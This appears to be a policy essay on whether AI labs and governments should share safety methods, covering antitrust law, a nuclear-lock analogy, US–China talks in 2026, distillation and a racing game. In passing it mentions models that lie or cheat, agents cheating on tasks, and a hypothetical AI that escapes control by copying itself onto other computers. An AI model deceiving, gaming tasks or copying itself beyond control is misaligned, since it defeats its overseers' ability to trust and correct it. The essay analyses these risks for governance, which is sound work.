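Labs already publish safety research, exchange jailbreaks through the Frontier Model Forum and test each other's models without an antitrust exemption. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Hanley and Rao go further, calling the request for an exemption "a ruse". Labs also have commercial reasons to keep their methods secret, and they can cite competition law as a more respectable excuse.

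Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption, even for agreements to slow AI down. Many still wanted official guidance. One pointed out that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition.

The opposing argument is that legal uncertainty may deter a company from cooperating even when the cooperation is lawful. If its lawyers see a 1% chance that a private briefing will lead to a lawsuit costing $500 million, the expected cost is $5 million. The company may gain less than that from sharing a method that mainly protects people who aren't its customers.

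The law has also become less clear. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which had described some arrangements the agencies would not normally challenge. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on a replacement, and several organisations urged them to cover AI safety. New guidelines would reassure labs about government lawsuits, but private parties could still sue.

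The most specific evidence that labs hold back is the testimony to Congress of Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's director. He said that members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation, the practice of training a model on a rival's outputs, and that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it at all. Meserole speaks for companies that would benefit from clearer legal protection, but the claim is plausible. His testimony is weaker evidence about safety methods, because countering distillation might require competitors to agree on which customers to block, which is legally riskier than explaining a training method.

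Labs could test how much the law matters by asking the Justice Department to review a specific plan, such as monthly technical briefings on how to stop agents from cheating. If the department had no objection and the labs still didn't hold the briefings, the law would probably not be their main reason for not sharing.

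## Should safety methods be shared with geopolitical rivals?

When the rival lab is in a hostile country, national security usually matters more than competition law. A government has to decide whether to let a safety method reach people who may one day use AI against it. The United States faced a similar decision about nuclear weapons safety in the early 1960s and chose to help the Soviet Union.

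### Nuclear locks

A permissive action link is a lock built into a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without a code. Senior commanders release the code only when they want the weapon used. The United States wanted these locks partly because it kept many of its weapons at allied bases in Europe, where foreign troops might have seized them. President Kennedy ordered locks for those weapons in 1962.

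The American government also wanted the Soviet Union to have locks on its nuclear weapons. A Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders could have started a war that destroyed American cities, so better locks on Soviet weapons made Americans safer. A lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful or a missile more accurate. The early locks were simple enough that American officials could share the basic designs without revealing how American warheads worked.

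When China asked for help with such locks in the 1990s, however, the United States refused. By then the locks were much more sophisticated and more closely integrated with the rest of the weapon, so a useful explanation could have revealed a good deal about American warheads. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration considered giving the locks to Pakistan and decided against it, but paid for less sensitive help such as training and equipment for guarding nuclear sites. Pakistan also worried that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling its weapons.

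The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), explains such differences largely by how complex the technology is. A country can share a simple device by describing it, but sharing a complex one also requires tacit knowledge, which engineers pass on by working together. That is hard to arrange unless the scientists on both sides already trust each other. American and Russian scientists had some of that trust by the 1990s, when they worked together to secure Russia's nuclear material. In 1988, each country had let the other's scientists measure the size of a nuclear explosion at its test site.

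American and Chinese scientists never got as far. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) describes China as a latecomer eager to learn from a much stronger partner. Exchanges between the two countries' weapons laboratories began in the 1990s but ended within a few years, amid accusations that China had stolen American warhead designs. The countries opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. According to NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear threats, their rivalry has since derailed official work on the subject, although experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026.

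### How well the comparison fits AI

The American motive for sharing applies to AI too. If a Chinese company lost control of an AI system that could copy itself onto other computers, the damage might well reach the United States. Ding's point about complexity also applies. A lab can explain a test for cheating in a few pages, but to share a training method that needs constant adjustment, the lab's engineers may have to work inside the rival's systems.

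The main difference between sharing nuclear weapon locks and sharing alignment techniques is capability spillover. RLHF made language models much more useful, while a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. But even a pure safety device can have an indirect effect, because a government that trusts its locks may put weapons in more places or keep more of them ready to fire. Similarly, an army that trusts its AI may use it for more tasks.

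The United States was also helping only one government, which already had nuclear weapons. A published alignment technique is available to every developer in the world, and a private briefing to a Chinese company may reach the Chinese government too.

Adoption was uncertain even for locks on nuclear weapons. Some American commanders worried that codes would delay a launch in wartime, a drawback much like an alignment tax. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that the unlock code for American Minuteman missiles was eight zeros for years, though the Air Force denied it.

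An alignment technique may stop working on the next generation of models, whereas nuclear weapons change slowly enough that one explanation of how to lock them could remain useful for many years. A lab that wanted a rival's models to stay safe would have to go on sharing new methods, which takes more trust than a single disclosure.

### Four risks and four areas

Bucknall and colleagues compare the risks of several kinds of technical cooperation between rival countries. They consider whether cooperation could advance the frontier or help the rival catch up, along with two risks that matter less between companies in the same country. First, cooperation could expose national secrets unrelated to AI. For example, researchers estimating how much damage AI-assisted hackers could do to a country's computer networks may need to know where those networks are weak. Second, cooperation could allow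 sabotage, such as one side planting a hidden flaw in shared software.

They consider four areas of research and judge the first two in the table to be easier.

| Area | Example | What could go wrong | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors could learn about a data centre's hardware and security | Easier |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | A country could push for rules that favour its own companies | Easier |
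| Infrastructure | Building a shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner could use it to develop dangerous systems | Harder |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | A rival could use the testers' methods to improve its own models | Harder |

Verification confirms a claim that someone has already made. If China says a training run used a certain amount of computing power, a device that confirms the figure doesn't help anyone train a better model. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly unarmed planes with sensors of an agreed resolution over each other's territory, so each country knows in advance how much the other can see.

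The main danger is in developing the checking methods. Engineers may need to know a lot about a rival's chips, and a rival that helps design a checking device could add a way to cheat it. The paper suggests developing these devices in the open and paying people to find flaws.

Protocols carry little risk because they mostly record common knowledge, and neither side needs access to the other's models. A country could agree to test models for dangerous capabilities before release without explaining how it tests them.

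Evaluations are harder to share because the testers' methods can spread capability and joint testing might require access to models that a company hasn't released. Infrastructure is difficult to share because most of it has many uses, although partners who share a cluster can also see more of what the others are doing.

### Are the easier areas worth the effort?

Bucknall and colleagues chose not to examine the benefits of cooperating in each area. This seriously limits their ranking, because the information that makes sharing risky is often also what makes it useful. A protocol that records common knowledge gives a rival almost nothing new, so it can't supply a skill the rival lacks. It can still help a developer that knows what to do but won't do it alone, if the developer trusts others to follow the same protocol.

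Verification is useful only with an agreement to verify, and the United States and China have no agreement to limit AI training. But the research may have to come before an agreement. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but they argued for years about how to measure the explosions. Joint measurements in 1988 helped settle the argument, and the treaty came into force in 1990. Working out how to check AI could take at least as long. According to Bucknall and colleagues, methods for verifying the use of computing power are at an early stage, and methods for proving that a language model meets a safety specification are badly underdeveloped.

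The other two areas contain some easy cases. Evaluation software such as Inspect is already public. Bucknall and colleagues say that tests of whether a model produces false or biased content need not reveal national secrets. Tests of whether a model lies or cheats seem similarly safe to share. But a detailed protocol for testing a model's knowledge of biological weapons could be very sensitive. The risk of sharing therefore depends more on what a government reveals than on which of the four areas the work belongs to.

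None of the four areas covers training methods that make a model safer, though these methods cause most capability spillover. The same four risks can still be used to assess them. Suppose an American lab has found a way to train agents not to cheat. A paper describing the method would give a Chinese rival some capability if the method also made agents better at their work, but it would offer no opportunity for sabotage and need not reveal any secrets. If the lab's engineers helped the rival apply the method, each side might learn how the other's unreleased models work, and each would have an opportunity to sabotage the other.

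American export rules generally don't apply to information that a company publishes for everyone, but they can apply to private technical help for a foreign company. A lab that privately helps only one Chinese developer may therefore face more legal trouble than a lab that puts the method online.

### What American and Chinese researchers already share

Researchers in the United States and China publish together more than researchers in any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. In 2017 China passed Britain as the most common source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers. It was still first in the most recent full year they counted, although most American safety papers had no foreign co-authors. These counts don't show whether any developer used the results. They also stop before 2023, so they don't show how the recent rivalry has affected joint work.

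Company research has crossed borders too. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998. In 2015 a team there introduced residual networks, which made it practical to train much deeper neural networks, and developers around the world adopted them. Advocates of openness can point out that American companies benefited from this work. Bucknall and colleagues also note that foreign companies' joint ventures gave China's technology industry a significant boost.

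Senior Chinese and Western researchers have met since 2023 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety to discuss AI risk. At a meeting in Venice in 2024, they proposed verification as an area for cooperation. Such meetings can build the kind of trust that Ding considers necessary for sharing complex technology, but the researchers can't commit their governments or the AI companies to anything.

Official contact has been more limited. The US and Chinese governments met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November their leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In October 2025, after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, the Chinese government listed AI among the areas where the countries could cooperate.

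Talks became more frequent in 2026. A summit in Beijing in May produced an agreement to begin a new round of AI safety talks (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents that could affect national security. *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026) quotes him calling for more transparency between the two leading AI powers. Five days later, Trump and Xi ended their meetings in Washington by agreeing to set up the alert channel and hold regular talks. The two governments' statements are nearly identical, except that the American one says "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one says "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*).

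 Neither of the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) mentions sharing alignment techniques.

Bessent said in November that he also expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The risk would depend on how much detail officials shared. They would reveal little by agreeing that companies should test models for hacking skill, but much more by explaining how American testers got a model to break into a network.

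The alert channel may be useful even if neither country shares its safety methods. If an AI agent began attacking banks in both countries, a quick call could stop each government from blaming the other. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel or what will happen after an alert. Without a shared definition of a serious incident, a government could easily decide that an embarrassing failure didn't qualify.

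After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, but it is still a rule about how to use AI and involves no exchange of technology.

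The United States has kept trying to limit China's access to advanced chips. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it left export controls out of the September talks, and *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (CNA, 2026) describes new American restrictions on AI chips around the time of the Shenzhen summit. Restricting chips is compatible with sharing safety methods. A Chinese company short of chips can still use a better test for deception, but it will have more trouble turning a capability spillover into a much more powerful model.

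### Distillation

In September 2026 the United States accused six Chinese companies of distillation, or training their models on the outputs of American ones. A company sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. It can do this without having the stronger model's weights or knowing how that model was trained.

The technique is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. People disagree about whether it is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones or only one of several. American officials have an interest in making Chinese progress look borrowed, and Chinese developers in claiming more of the credit.

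If Chinese companies have caught up mainly through distillation, published safety papers can't be the main cause. A paper that helps a model follow instructions may add little for a company that can already train on millions of answers from a model that follows instructions well. If the paper alone would save the company 30 days of work, but distillation already provides 80% of the same improvement, then the paper saves it only six days.

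The argument has limits. A company that relies on distillation can copy what a stronger model does, but to get ahead of that model it may need the underlying method, which a safety paper could explain. The six days would become 30 if American labs found a way to stop distillation. If distillation is only one of several reasons for China's progress, published research may be another, and safety papers could matter more.

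Distillation also strengthens the case for sharing. A company that trains its model on another model's answers can leave out the refusals, and DeepSeek's models remained far easier to misuse than American ones in government tests. If capabilities spread to rivals whether or not anyone wants them to, but safeguards spread much less, withholding safety methods may leave rivals with powerful models and weak safeguards.

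### The security case against sharing

The case for refusing to help a rival country rests on how much could depend on who leads in AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing to build AGI, set out the assumptions of those who favour it: someone could build AGI soon; whoever controls it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage, or enough power to dominate the world; a country's security depends on who that is; and at least one other country is racing or soon will be. If all this is true, even a small capability spillover could be too much, because a few weeks' difference might decide the outcome.

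A security official could also object to sharing a method that has no capability spillover, because the user of a well-aligned system might be a hostile army or secret police force. Commanders hesitate to rely on weapons software that ignores orders or that an enemy can hijack. A method that fixes those faults makes the software more useful in war, even if the model scores no better on any test. On this view, American labs should welcome unreliability in a rival's agents.

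The sharing country also cannot easily check what it gets in return. A rival could accept the method, use it in its military systems and keep its own safety research secret. The leading country has less to learn from an exchange than the one behind it, as in the early nuclear contacts that Hecker describes. Stafford and Trager's proposal to trade technology for restraint would at least give the leader something back, which publishing the method would not.

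These arguments are strong if the main danger is deliberate use of AI by a hostile government, but much weaker if it is an accident or a loss of control, since the rival's government would also want to prevent that and its failure to do so could harm everyone. Former American officials quoted by Chow add that safety talks benefit the leader's national security because they can reveal how far China has advanced and where it is vulnerable. This also gives Chinese officials a reason to be guarded.

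Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to describe how supporters of racing see the choice. Each country gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is the better choice whatever the other country does, although both countries would be better off if neither raced than if both did. The order of the payoffs matters much more than the exact numbers.

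The game changes once the danger of racing is included. Suppose each country that races adds an expected loss of $c$ to both countries, because an accident would hurt them both. One country's payoffs are then:

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | $3$ | $-c$ |
| It races | $4-c$ | $2-2c$ |

If $c$ is below 1, each country still does better by racing. If $c$ is between 1 and 2, each prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. If $c$ is above 2, holding back is always better.

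A shared safety method lowers $c$, and whether that helps depends on what the countries are already doing. Suppose it cuts $c$ from 1.5 to 0.8. If both countries were racing anyway, each one's payoff rises from −1 to 0.4. But if both were holding back, each had a payoff of 3 and can now get 3.2 by racing alone. If both then race, each ends up with 0.4. A method that makes racing safer could therefore do harm by leading countries that were holding back to race.

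The United States and China currently show little restraint in AI development that sharing safety methods could weaken. According to Sedensky, Trump has resisted calls to slow down because he thinks that would help China catch up. As long as neither country is holding back, the risk of weakening restraint gives American labs little reason to withhold tests for deception or cheating from Chinese developers. That risk would matter more if the two governments agreed to slow down and a new training method made it tempting to break the agreement.
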